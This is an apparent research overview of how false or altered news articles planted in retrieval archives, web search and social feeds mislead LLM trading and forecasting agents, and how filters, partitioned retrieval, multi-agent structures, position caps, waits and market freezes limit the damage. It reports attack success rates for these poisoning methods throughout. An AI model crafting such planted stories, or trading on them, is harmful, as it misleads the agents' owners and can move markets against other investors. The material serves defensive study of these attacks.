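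The filter did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean news, but this is weak reassurance because the stock forecaster was no more accurate than chance even without it. The filter's effect on decisions is more informative. It changed 27% of them on clean news, compared with 18% when the researchers simply reran the forecaster, so the filter accounted for about 9 percentage points. It also made the forecaster more cautious. Only 37% of the forecasts that had been large enough to trade on were still large enough and in the same direction.

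The filter was almost useless against genuine articles with one altered fact, because it removed them about as often as it removed untouched genuine passages. The altered articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter.

However, the altered articles were much less persuasive than the invented ones. Subtracting the 17% of answers that reverse in a repeat run on clean news leaves only about 15 percentage points that may be due to the altered fact. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only 46 questions.

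If the original publisher has signed an article and the agent requires the signature, altering one figure makes the check fail, however natural the new sentence looks. The passage filter is more useful for invented stories published without a signature. An agent's owner could use both, but would still lose a lot of genuine news.

Blocking all news would stop every one of these attacks, so a filter's success rate means little without its false-positive rate. Wang and Saxena propose comparing defences at the same false-positive rate, measured by decisions rather than articles. They would count a text-only filter as a real improvement if it halved the attack success rate with a false-positive rate of 5% or less. The closest figure for the passage filter, the 9 points of additional changed decisions, would miss the 5% target, although the two studies' measures don't match exactly.

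### Detecting machine-written text

Another kind of filter looks for text that a language model probably wrote. It uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words or word fragments, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th one before seeing it. A perplexity of 3 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between three equally likely words.

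Lu and Zhang's false articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. A perplexity filter that wrongly blocked 5% of genuine articles also blocked all the false ones. When the false articles used less predictable wording, the filter blocked only 31% of them, and the rest still changed 67% of "no" forecasts to "yes". Zhang and Stadie ran a related detector on the 230 articles drafted for their prediction-market questions, and 226 of them fell within the range of genuine news.

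Perplexity also doesn't directly measure whether a story is true, because a company may use a language model to write an accurate press release and a person can write a lie without one.

### When false stories are rare

Few of a filter's flags are correct when false items are rare, as the earlier example of one in a thousand showed. Suppose instead that 1% of the 10,000 items in an agent's feed are false, and a model flags items at the rates in the recognition test:

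| | Items | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| True | 9,900 | 4,554 | 5,346 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,652 | 5,348 |

Only 98 of the 4,652 flags, or about 2%, are correct. A flag therefore raises the chance that an item is false from 1% to about 2%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 46% to about 1% while the filter still caught 98% of the false items.

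The items that pass are much safer than the original feed, since only about one in 2,700 is false, but the agent loses 46% of its true news. Flags might be more useful as a signal to investigate further, though the agent would then have to investigate nearly half of everything it reads.

The share of false items can be much higher for one company on one morning than across the whole feed. If three stories about the pump maker appear and one is false, a flag on any of them is correct about half the time. The same filter could therefore be fairly informative about a small company under attack even if it is nearly useless across the feed, but the agent can't know in advance which situation it is in.

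### Looking for a record of the event

To check whether a story is true, an agent has to look for evidence the event would leave. Wang and Saxena found that invented regulatory and corporate events gave an attacker the most control over the direction of a trade, but they point out that these events are also the easiest for a defender to check. A trading halt shows up in the exchange's data, and a lawsuit appears in court records. For the pump maker, the agent could look for the order on the regulator's website.

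If an agent searches for a regulator's order within minutes of a news report, finding nothing is only weak evidence that the report is false, because the regulator may not have posted the order yet. Suppose the agent starts with an estimate of 30% that the report is true, and the regulator posts 10% of its real orders within ten minutes and 80% within an hour. If the agent finds nothing after ten minutes, its estimate should fall only to about 28%. If it finds nothing after an hour, its estimate should fall to about 8%.

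Some true events, such as private merger talks, leave no public record until someone announces them. Zhang and Stadie did not test a filter that runs its own searches, so it is unclear how many false stories such a filter would catch or how much true news it would delay.

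## Source diversity: when more sources and more agents help

An agent that finds no regulator's order against the pump maker can look for other reports of the halt. Nine more websites carrying the story can make it seem much safer to believe, even if they all copied the first and add no independent evidence. The false report about United Airlines spread this way, through several outlets that all repeated one old article.

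### What an independent report adds

Suppose an agent gives the halt a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. An outlet that makes its own inquiries has an 80% chance of reporting a real halt and a 20% chance of reporting an invented one, so each such report multiplies the odds by 4. One report raises the estimate to 31%, and three raise it to 88%. If the second and third outlets merely copied the first, the estimate should stay at 31%.

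An agent rarely knows for certain who copied whom. If c is the chance that an outlet copied an earlier report, its own report multiplies the odds by:

[c + 0.8(1 − c)] / [c + 0.2(1 − c)]

This is 4 when c is 0, 1.5 when c is 0.5 and about 1.07 when c is 0.9. If each of nine later reports has a 90% chance of being a copy, the ten reports together raise the estimate only to 44%, while ten independent reports would raise it to almost 100%.

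Long identical sentences are the clearest sign of copying, and software can find them quickly. An outlet that always publishes a minute after another probably does no reporting of its own. Two articles with different wording may also cite the same document or the same unnamed official.

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence that one outlet copied another than shared correct details are. Suppose reporters get a given detail wrong 5% of the time, in any of ten equally likely ways. Two reporters working independently will make the same mistake in about one in 4,000 articles. If one outlet copies the other, they will share a mistake whenever the original is wrong, which is about one in 20 articles. A shared mistake is therefore about 200 times as likely if one outlet copied the other. A shared correct detail is only weak evidence of copying, because careful reporters usually agree anyway.

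Truth discovery methods use such patterns to combine conflicting sources. A typical method starts by giving all sources equal weight and selecting the most widely supported version of each fact. It then scores the sources by how often they matched those versions, recounts with more weight on the high scorers, and repeats until the answers settle. Better versions also estimate which sources copy and reduce the weight of copied claims. Without that step, thirty sites that copy one another would get high scores for agreeing with a majority they created.

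These methods work better for old facts than for breaking news. They need a record of each source's past claims, and an imitation newspaper that opened last week has none. They also need competing answers to choose between, and no outlet publishes an article saying that the pump maker is still shipping as usual.

True company news also often has a single origin. If the regulator had really issued the order, every honest report would depend on it. A rule requiring two independent origins would delay the true story until a reporter reached the company. The number of origins matters less than whether the reports lead back to someone in a position to know.

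Several researchers recommend corroboration, but none of them has tested it. Wang and Saxena want agreement between feeds that share no sources, and they note that the number of reports means little when one attacker can post in several places. Zhang and Stadie suggest counting near-identical articles as one source, though they note that nobody has measured how much genuine news this rule would discard. The rule would catch plain copies, but comparing wording could miss reports that present one invented event as different kinds of story.

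### Partitioned retrieval

Partitioned retrieval limits how many forecasts a single passage can reach and then takes the median of the forecasts, so no one has to work out which sources copied which. Zhang and Stadie trace the principle to RobustRAG, a 2024 method for systems that answer questions from retrieved text, and the use of a median to a 2023 method for protecting numerical predictions.

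Zhang and Stadie split their news archive into eight parts by applying a fixed formula to each passage's identification number, which in effect assigns passages at random. Eight runs each search only a different part, read the five best passages and make a forecast. The system reports the median forecast, which is the average of the fourth and fifth when the eight are ranked.

Suppose the eight runs predict returns for the pump maker of −0.5%, −0.2%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.4%. The median is 0.4%. If the run that predicted 0.5% reads the false report and predicts −5% instead, the median falls only to 0.2%. The average falls from about 0.4% to about −0.3%, so a system that averages its runs would switch from predicting a gain to predicting a loss.

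With up to three misled runs, the median stays within the range of the honest forecasts. With four, it is the average of an honest forecast and a misled one, and with five or more the attacker controls it. Three misled runs can still change the forecast's direction. If the runs that predicted 0.5, 0.8 and 1.4 all switch to −5, the median is −0.35, a predicted fall, even though it lies between two honest forecasts. The median protects the direction of a forecast well only when the honest runs mostly agree.

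### How many parts the false articles reach

A randomly placed article misses a given part with a probability of 7/8, and k articles all miss it with a probability of (7/8)ᵏ. On average, k articles therefore reach this many of the eight parts:

8(1 − (7/8)ᵏ)

This should be an upper limit on the number of runs affected, because a run can have a false article in its part and still not retrieve it. The table compares the formula with Zhang and Stadie's measurements for invented articles and for genuine articles with one altered fact.

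| False articles | Parts reached, by the formula | Runs that retrieved an invented article | Runs that retrieved an altered article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 5.3 | not tested | 3.7 |
| 16 | 7.1 | not tested | 5.4 |

The 1.1 in the first row exceeds the supposed limit because the researchers distributed passages, not whole articles. An invented article of 300 to 500 words is split into two or three passages, which can end up in different parts.

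A single search of the whole archive usually misses a planted article, but a run that searches only the eighth of the archive containing it finds it nearly every time, because far fewer genuine passages compete with it. Partitioning therefore makes it almost certain that some run reads the false article, and relies on taking the median of all the runs' outputs to limit that run's influence.

Four articles can't reach a majority of the runs if each stays in one part. But there is a 41% chance that they land in four different parts and so reach half the runs, which is enough to pull the median towards the false story.

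### How well it works

When all eight runs read the false article, 82% of the opposing stock forecasts reversed, compared with 14% when only one run could read it. This comparison overstates the benefit of partitioning, since in practice not every run of an undefended system would find the article. When the systems searched for themselves on stock questions from ForecastBench, 22% of opposing forecasts reversed with a single search and 14% with partitioning.

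Four articles that presented the event in different ways raised the reversal rate under partitioning from 15% to 38%. In an ordinary eight-run system, where every run searched the whole archive, the rate rose from 20% to 33% on the same questions. About 30 questions are too few to establish that either system is safer.

Partitioning also changes forecasts when nobody is attacking. It altered 21% of decisions on clean news, compared with 9% when the researchers reran the ordinary eight-run system. It also reduced the response to a genuine new article by about a third. A true report that only one outlet has published appears in only one part, so taking the median suppresses its effect as it would a false report's. Partitioning therefore does the most harm when news is fresh, which is when a trading agent could profit from it.

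Lu and Zhang divided the evidence more finely. Their forecaster made a separate forecast from each article that passed its relevance filter, plus one with no article, and took the median. With one false article, 18% of the "no" forecasts changed to "yes", not far above the 12% to 13% that changed by chance. With five, 52% changed, compared with 74% without the defence. The median combined only about seven forecasts, so five false articles could produce a majority of them.

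Unlike most defences, this one improved forecasts on clean news, lowering the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. Reading one article at a time removed the small models' tendency to give higher forecasts when they read more articles, so a stronger model without that tendency might not benefit.

### Partitioning with a filter

Zhang and Stadie then applied their passage filter within each part, so that every run discarded suspicious passages before making a forecast. The filter is weak against altered articles, and partitioning becomes less effective as the number of false articles of any kind grows.

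| Attack | Reversed with partitioning | Reversed with partitioning and filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented article | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented articles | 38% | 11% |
| 4 altered articles | 17% | 7% |
| 8 altered articles | 19% | 14% |
| 16 altered articles | 26% | 18% |

The combination held up at four articles, since about 9% of opposing forecasts reverse even when the ordinary eight-run system is rerun with no false article. At sixteen articles, it failed by a criterion the researchers had set in advance. For 38% of the questions, an altered article then survived the filter in more than half of the runs.

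The failure is partial. The 18% rate is twice the background rate but far below the rate for an invented article against an undefended model, partly because altered articles are less persuasive. It is also based on just 42 questions, with a margin of error from 8% to 29%. Nobody has tested more than sixteen.

This protection has drawbacks even when there is no attack. The combination changed 29% of decisions on clean news and discarded 39% of the genuine passages. The share of forecasts too small to trade on rose from 62% to 76%. Each forecast took 48 model calls, 40 to check passages and eight to forecast.

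### Why web-searching systems can't partition

Only someone who controls the archive can split it. A commercial search engine ranks results from its whole index, and a customer can't restrict a search to a random eighth of it. The AIA Forecaster and the Grok system normally search the open web, so the two systems most exposed to planted articles can't use this defence. They already combine several forecasts, but those forecasts share one search engine, so the same false article can reach most of them.

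Lu and Zhang's version needs no control of the index because it divides the articles after the search. But false articles written for a question tend to pass the relevance filter more easily than real ones, so a handful of them could form a majority of the remaining articles. A web-searching system could instead give each of its agents a different set of websites. Zhang and Stadie mention isolating agents by source as an untested possibility. This would fail if the false story had spread to sites in most of the sets.

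### Teams that read the same feed

Many trading systems divide the work among several agents with different roles. Wang and Saxena compared three such teams with a single agent. Model calls fill all the roles. In the first team, a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to a trader. In the second, analysts of the company's finances, its price indicators and market sentiment all report to an aggregator, which briefs the trader. In the third, three analysts form their own views and debate them for two rounds, and the trader then reads the whole record. Each team made 200 decisions under attack, across eight stocks.

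| Added text | Single agent | Chain | Central aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Fake panels of technical indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Same claim from several apparent sources | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| One-sided selections of evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Slanted commentary | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

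Wang and Saxena suggest that the aggregator compares the false claim with the other analysts' reports and the real indicators, so the trader receives a cautious summary instead of the original claim. In the debate, the analysts repeat the claim to one another, and the trader sees three analysts who appear to agree. The false story appeared in at least one agent's output in every run of all three teams, so the successful teams didn't remove it, but their traders declined to act on it.

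This is good evidence that structure matters, but not that diverse sources help. The aggregator's three analysts read the same feed and differ in what they are told to look for, so the test doesn't show what would happen if they read different news.

A team could also get a low score by ignoring news. Wang and Saxena partly checked for this by comparing each team with its own decisions on clean news, which gave 10% for the aggregator, 31% for the chain and 84% for the debate. The aggregator team made the same clean-news decisions as the single agent on all eight stocks, but only one of those decisions was a trade, so the check is weak. Nobody tested whether the team's trader would act on a true and important report. The cautious summary behind the 9% score might also stop the trader from selling after a real halt at the pump maker.

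### Teams with one poisoned channel

A test with separate channels comes from Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*. One analyst read social media posts, another read news and a third read company financial data. The researchers added strongly negative posts about Apple to the social media channel only, until they made up between 15% and 75% of the posts that the analyst read. They measured the average change in each agent's forecast:

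belief shift = average of (forecast under attack − forecast on clean data)

The social media analyst's forecast shifted by −0.8 to −1.4. The coordinator combined the three analysts' reports, and its forecast shifted by −0.4 to −0.6. The two clean channels therefore reduced the effect by about half or a little more. Posts with randomly positive or negative sentiment did little damage.

The team also tried other ways of combining the reports. One design had two coordinators that exchanged views. Another had one coordinator look only for good news and one only for bad. In a third, three coordinators combined different pairs of channels, and a final coordinator gave less weight to whichever of them disagreed with the rest. The table gives the largest loss of return, in percentage points, in the month tested for two models.

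| Structure | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| One coordinator | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Two coordinators | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Good-news and bad-news coordinators | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Overlapping pairs of channels | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The last three designs rank the same with both models, but the ordinary team does not, although Sua and colleagues conclude that the ranking is stable. With Qwen2.5-7B and 75% false posts, the ordinary team, which has one coordinator, lost 6.1 points, while the single agent lost 4.7.

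The design with overlapping pairs is closest to partitioned retrieval. The attack barely affected one of its three coordinators, probably because that coordinator combined news and financial data and never read the social media analyst's report. The final coordinator therefore always had one view the attacker could not reach.

The returns are weak evidence because they come from one stock, Apple, between 1 November and 1 December 2021. Apple's shares rose that month, so an agent that sold or avoided the stock because of the posts missed a gain. In a falling month, the same posts might have saved it money. The returns also did not closely track the agents' beliefs. The final forecast of the good-news and bad-news design shifted nearly as far as the ordinary coordinator's, but the design lost much less.

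### When a vote fails

Na and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*. They compared four ways of combining a market analyst, a social media analyst and a news analyst. One in ten of the articles the news analyst read was false, and the table shows how often these false articles moved the team to the action the attacker wanted.

| Model and attacker's aim | Majority vote | Analysts revise, then average | Chain | Central agent |
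|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, sell | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1, buy | 44% | 14% | 42% | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B, sell | 4% | 29% | 23% | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B, buy | 43% | 85% | 78% | 67% |

With GPT-4.1, false reasons to sell almost never swayed the majority vote, but false reasons to buy succeeded 44% of the time. This was because at least one clean analyst already wanted to buy on 45% of the days that counted in the buying test, so the misled news analyst's vote completed a majority of two. A majority vote protects a team whose honest members agree, but an attacker can cast the deciding vote when they are split. The median has the same weakness when honest forecasts disagree. When the researchers poisoned two of the three channels, false reasons to buy succeeded 69% of the time.

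Na et al. tried to summarize each structure with a score, which is 0 for a vote and 1/(1 + k) otherwise, where k is the number of extra stages that combine or revise reports before the decision. Across the four structures, the score followed the average success rate closely for both models. But they devised it after seeing the results, and it had almost no predictive value for individual tests (rank correlation of 0.18).

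Na and colleagues' central agent looks worse in the overall averages than Wang and Saxena's aggregator, partly because those averages include hidden instructions and tampering with an agent's own prompt. Against false news alone, the central agent did better than the chain in three of the four rows. The central agent also makes the trading decision itself, while Wang and Saxena's aggregator passes a summary to a separate trader. The models, markets and definitions of success differ too, so the gap between 9% and 67% can't be attributed to structure alone.

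All four team structures did better than a single agent in Na and colleagues' pooled buying tests. The gain was large with GPT-4.1 (29% to 48% for the teams, compared with 70% for the single agent; lower is better) and smaller with Qwen3-235B (60% to 82%, compared with 88%). An owner can expect some protection from a team, but should test it with the model and the kind of news it will use.

The team that earns the most on clean news may also be hurt the most by false news. In the buying tests with GPT-4.1, the voting team's lead over simply buying the same shares fell from 12.3 percentage points on clean news to 0.3 with false news. The central agent's lead fell from 5.4 points to 1.4.

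### Diversity across the market

Reading more sources may make an agent safer but the market less diverse. Suppose eight independent feeds cover the pump maker, and one carries the false report. If each of the thousand agents reads a single feed and the agents are spread evenly across the feeds, the report can reach 125 of them. If three quarters of those make the wrong trade, 94 sell. If every agent reads all eight feeds, the report can reach all thousand, and up to 750 sell.

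One advantage of agents that read all eight feeds is that they can see that seven carry no such report. This helps only if they are designed to respond to the absence, and the experiments on forecasts suggest that models seldom do so unprompted. Neither arrangement helps if the feeds all reprint the same wire stories.

Spreading agents across feeds resembles partitioned retrieval, with the market price in place of the median. Unlike a median, though, a price responds to the sum of all orders, so the 94 sellers would still move it, by about an eighth as much as 750 would. The other 906 agents could hold or buy. Wang and Saxena argue, though they did not measure this, that disagreement among human traders has always supplied such buyers and that there will be fewer among agents with the same feeds and models.

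### Who would pay

Diversity inside one system is fairly cheap. Wang and Saxena put the price of a GPT-4o-mini call at about $0.0005, so a forecast with 48 calls costs 2.4 cents. An owner who wants ten forecasts on each of 250 trading days would pay $60 a year, compared with $1.25 if each forecast used a single call. The $60 is nearly 2% of a $3,600 account, and a stronger model would cost more. The owner who pays also gets the benefit, so some may think it worth the money.

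Diversity across the market is harder to finance, because most of the benefit goes to other people. An owner who moves to a less popular feed is no less likely to be fooled, but gains by being fooled at a different time from everyone else. In the earlier example, 280 agents drove the small stock down by 4%, so the average seller received about 2% less than the starting price, or $58 on a $2,900 trade. A separate feed costing $10 a month would have to prevent about two such losses a year to pay for itself. Every other shareholder would gain a little from the smaller crowd of sellers without paying anything.

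Brokers and the companies that supply assistants could do this more cheaply, since they choose the default news source for many customers at once. A broker could assign different default feeds to different customers, but the customers who got slower or poorer news might reasonably object. The broker doesn't bear the loss when its customers sell together, so it has little reason to accept those complaints unless a regulator requires different feeds or a public incident makes the risk look expensive.

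## Limits on what an agent may do with unconfirmed news

Even an agent with good checks and varied sources will treat some false stories as true. Its owner or broker can reduce the damage by limiting how much and how soon it trades on unconfirmed news. Researchers have tested loss limits and automatic freezes, but only in a simulated market. Waiting periods, approval for trades above a certain size, and caps tied to confirmation are still mostly proposals.

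### Smaller trades on weaker evidence

Wang and Saxena propose giving each news item a trust score between 0 and 1. The score would depend on whether the item fits the agent's market data, whether it concerns the right company, and whether other sources agree. Ordinary software would then limit how much the agent could change its holdings, with the limit proportional to the score.

On a report with a score of 0.2, an agent could sell only $580 of the pump maker's shares instead of $2,900. If all 280 misled agents in the earlier example had this cap, their total sales would drop from about $800,000 to about $160,000, and the small stock would fall 0.8% instead of 4%.

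The cap has to apply to the whole event, because ten reports of one invented halt could otherwise justify ten sales of $580. A campaign could also raise the score by placing the story in several sources. The cap would also limit an owner to a fifth of the gain when the agent reads a true early report. Wang and Saxena expect developers to adopt caps before most other defences because caps require little new software, but they don't report testing one.

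Another rule could reduce or postpone a bet when a single article opens a large gap between a forecaster's estimate and the market price. For example, it might apply when a prediction-market contract costs 55 cents and one new article raises the forecaster's estimate from 60% to 95%. Lu and Zhang's results give this idea some support, since market prices were much more accurate than their forecaster even on clean news. But a forecaster can profit only by disagreeing with the price, and true early news opens the same gap. The rule would also become less useful once other misled agents had moved the price toward the false estimate. It appears to be untested against planted news.

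### When to wait

Let p be the probability that the report about the pump maker is true. An agent that acts at once gains G if the report is true and loses L if it is false. If the agent checks first, the price moves in the meantime, and only a share δ of the gain is left. Assuming the check is reliable, the agent then trades only on true reports. The expected results are:

Act at once: pG − (1 − p)L

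Check first: pδG

Acting at once is better only if:

p > L / (L + (1 − δ)G)

With L = G and δ = 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 71%. The table gives the threshold for other values.

| Share of the gain left after checking | Threshold if L = G | Threshold if L = 5G |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 98% |
| 60% | 71% | 93% |
| 30% | 59% | 88% |
| 0% | 50% | 83% |

Competition on speed reduces δ, the share of the gain that remains after checking. Suppose the loss from trading on a false report, L, equals the gain from trading on a true one, G, and every trader thinks the report is 60% likely to be true. If they all check first and 60% of the gain remains, each expects to earn 0.36G, compared with 0.20G for acting at once. But if a few traders act immediately, the price moves and less of the gain is left. Once less than a third remains, the others do better by acting at once too. They can all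 end up trading on an unchecked report and expecting 0.20G, because a trader who waits alone loses the gain to faster rivals. The rush may well reduce G too.

A large crowd also increases L, because agents that sell near the bottom lose more when the price recovers. This gives an agent a reason to wait only if it expects a large crowd.

A less reliable check is less worth waiting for. If the check catches only half of false reports, L/2 replaces L in the formula, and the 71% threshold falls to 56%.

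The calculation also requires a reasonable estimate of p, which language models don't consistently provide. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, showed three recent models several old hoaxes. GPT-5.6 Luna kept its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about false reports of explosions at the White House and the Pentagon, and 307 of those answers mentioned a need for confirmation. But it sold everything every time it was shown a forged press release, and it sold in 77% of cases after an invented, unsourced report of an SEC investigation.

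An owner could use ordinary software to impose a fixed waiting period before the agent trades on unconfirmed news. A half-hour wait would have been long enough for the SEC to deny the false bitcoin post in 2024, but not for Avon to deny the false takeover bid in 2015.

If every agent waited exactly half an hour, they would all still trade at the same time. Random waits would spread out the orders. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a false headline always caused a crash when 400 agents made decisions every four minutes. When each agent had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, only 13% of runs crashed, but with 600 agents on such varied intervals, 97% still did.

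### Human approval

Many systems that could ask for approval don't require it. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined 26 systems for trading or analysing options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price by a certain date. Seventeen could place orders without a mandatory human step. Eight of the 26 were interfaces from brokers and exchanges, including Webull, tastytrade, TradeStation, Alpaca and the three brokers described at the start. At tastytrade, an agent must preview an order before placing it, but it can do both within a minute, so no person has to see the order.

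An owner could require approval only for trades above a certain size, so that small ones go through automatically. The limit should probably be a share of the account rather than a fixed dollar amount. With a $5,000 limit, an agent could sell everything in a $3,600 account without approval, and a thousand such sales could move a small stock.

Approval can also take a long time, for example if the owner is asleep. The owner may also have read the same false story. The attack experiments had no human approvers, so they don't show how many bad orders owners would stop. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, doubts that firms can realistically have a person oversee every action, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

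### Loss limits and automatic freezes

The best evidence on limits comes from *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, which simulates a one-hour market with a single stock worth $100. Each agent owns 300 shares and buys or sells as often as one of the three tested models did in similar conditions. Other traders buy when the price falls below $100. In one test, a false headline about an SEC investigation reaches about 93% of the agents. In another, a large seller causes a crash without any false news.

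Wang and Saxena tested several controls:

- A freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes if the price falls within a minute by more than three times its usual variation.
- Hard limits stop an agent from holding more than 300 shares, and from trading at all after it loses 3% of a full position.
- A second-source rule blocks trades on a headline that nobody else has confirmed.
- A price band imitates the rule that American exchanges apply to large stocks.

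The table shows the average largest fall with 400 agents based on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Control | False headline | Crash without false news |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Price band | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Second-source rule | 0.1% | 17.3% |

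Hard limits helped less against the headline because agents sold before they had lost anything. The freeze worked better because the first sales triggered it before most orders had arrived. A broker could apply both controls without judging any news, since they depend only on prices and holdings.

The 0.1% figure for the second-source rule follows from the assumption that the false headline had no second source. When the rule failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs crashed. Adding the freeze and the hard limits prevented those crashes.

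A loss limit can deepen a fall in price if it makes the agent sell. A stop-loss, a common type of order, sells the shares when the price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena's agents used stop-losses at 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each round of sales triggered the next. A limit that stops the agent from trading avoids this, although the owner keeps the shares while their price falls.

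In the simulation, the freeze protected owners after true bad news rather than trapping them. When the company lost 8% of its value, the agents without controls pushed the price at least 9.6% below the new value, and their owners ended up worse off than if they had held. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

The freeze also stopped trading when nothing was wrong, because the agents' own trades could set it off. In a calm hour, it stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini 3.5 Flash agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes each, 2.4 freezes would take up 24 minutes of the hour. A less sensitive trigger reduced the averages to 0.2 and 1.5 and still gave most of the protection.

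The simulation makes crashes look easier to cause than they probably are with today's retail agents. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 in shares. Wang and Saxena note that Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agent accounts by September 2026. Dividing the $250 million that its chief executive mentioned in October by that number suggests an average of about $1,700 per account, so it would take roughly 18 times as many real accounts to sell the same amount. The comparison between controls is more useful than the number of agents, though it still assumes a market where some traders always know the right price.

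### Limits in existing products

Few published designs include such limits. Wang and Saxena inspected seven academic trading systems with public code, and none enforced a stop-loss, position cap or loss limit outside the model. Of the 22 options systems that could place orders, ten enforced some limit outside the model before an order went out, and only four calculated and enforced a maximum loss. These counts cover only safeguards that the developers or brokers documented, so they may miss others that brokers run.

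Maximum loss matters especially for options, because a small order can carry a large risk. Suppose an agent receives $100 for an option that may oblige it to buy 100 shares at $100 each. It also buys an option that lets it sell them at $95. After the $100 it received, the most it can lose is $400. If misleading news persuades the agent to leave out the protective option, it can lose $9,900, even though its view of the company hasn't changed. A limit on the number of contracts would allow both trades, while a $500 limit on the possible loss would block the unprotected one.

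Wang and Saxena found that 13 of the 26 systems, including six of the eight broker interfaces, allowed trades that could lose an unlimited amount. Robinhood's order tool doesn't offer unprotected options of this kind.

### What broker and exchange rules catch

American and European rules already require some limits outside the model. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders above preset credit or capital limits. In the European Union, the RTS 6 standard requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them and to be able to cancel all unfilled orders at once.

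These controls are good at catching an order for a million shares that should have been for a thousand, but they would not catch a customer's agent selling $2,900 of shares the customer owns. A thousand such orders would each pass unless the broker also looked for many agents making the same trade at once.

Whether a price band pauses trading depends on the speed and size of the fall. For large American stocks, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. In 300 runs of Wang and Saxena's simulation, the false headline never triggered this pause, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and pulled the average down with the price. Smaller companies usually have a wider band of 10%, so a 4% fall in the pump maker's shares would not trigger a pause either.

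Market-wide trading halts in the US begin only when the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close. An exchange can also halt one stock while it waits for news, but someone has to notice the problem first. In 2008, the halt in United's shares came too late to stop their fall.

### Regulators' rules and warnings

Regulators have mostly responded to trading agents by applying existing rules and issuing warnings. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, said in its 2026 oversight report that its rules still apply when firms use generative AI (Taft's *AI In The Crosshairs*, 2026). In January 2026 it warned that agents might act without meaningful human validation, but it added no rules specific to the technology (Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI*, 2026). FINRA's chief information officer repeated in October that AI doesn't change firms' supervisory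 duties (IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*).

A broker therefore has to supervise its own AI tools. It is less clear how far this duty covers an outside agent that a customer connects, and Robinhood disclaims any monitoring of such agents. In June 2026, Democrats on a House committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about trading agents, including some about herding. The questions have no legal force. The Democrats argued that trading by AI agents raises serious questions about brokers' responsibilities and AI developers' accountability, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

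The Bank of England's warnings have become stronger during 2026. In April, its Financial Policy Committee judged that financial firms' use of advanced AI did not yet pose a systemic risk, but that the risk could grow quickly (CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*). In June, Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility if they responded alike to the same triggers. Computer Weekly reported that the Bank was considering market-wide kill switches and running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which designs cause herding.

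Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that by November the committee had examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described recent incidents as evidence that agents are hard to control, alone or in groups, and warned about reliance on common technologies and providers. None of these statements requires a broker to limit an agent's trades.

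The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, has also warned that common AI models could make markets move together, as CNA notes. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, reported that warnings from the board, FINRA and a Canadian regulator focused instead on high share valuations, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks.

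### How to measure a defence

A defence's attack success rate means little without its false-positive rate. Suppose one filter lets 10% of attacks succeed but blocks 40% of true stories, while a second lets 25% succeed but blocks only 5% of true stories. To compare them fairly, a tester would loosen the first filter until it also blocked 5% of true stories. If 45% of attacks then succeeded, the second filter would be better.

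Wang and Saxena provide software for this comparison. It places a defence between the news and the agent, replays the same false items, and measures the defence's effect on genuine news. It then repeats the test at different levels of strictness to show the whole trade-off.

Their benchmarks are the undefended agent, at 62%, and the team with a central aggregator, at 9.5% with a false-positive rate of about zero. The false-positive rate was measured on only eight decisions, and a defence that spoiled 30% of decisions would have about a 6% chance of getting all eight right. A text filter that met their target, described earlier, would halve the 62% to 31%, which is much worse than the team's 9.5%, although Wang and Saxena write that such a filter would improve on the team.

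Wang and Saxena count any change in the number of shares as a successful attack, so their measure would show no benefit from a position cap that reduced a mistaken sale from 100 shares to 10. Tests of position caps should instead measure the average amount of money traded because of false stories. Tests of waiting periods should measure the profit lost on true news, and should include important true stories that only one outlet has reported so far.

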